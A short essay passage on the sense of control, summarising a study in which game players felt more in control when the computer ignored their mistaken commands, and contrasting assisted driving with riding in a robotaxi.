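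Assistance can make people feel more in control. In a difficult computer game with delayed responses, participants felt more in control when the computer ignored their mistaken commands than when it carried out all of them. Wen and colleagues suggest that people care whether the result matches what they intended, even if they didn't produce every movement. They therefore recommend systems that detect what a driver wants to do and help her do it. This could help someone who shares control with a car, but a robotaxi passenger has no driving to do. If she feels no control when the car merges, she is right, but her feeling isn't evidence of whether the car feels in control.
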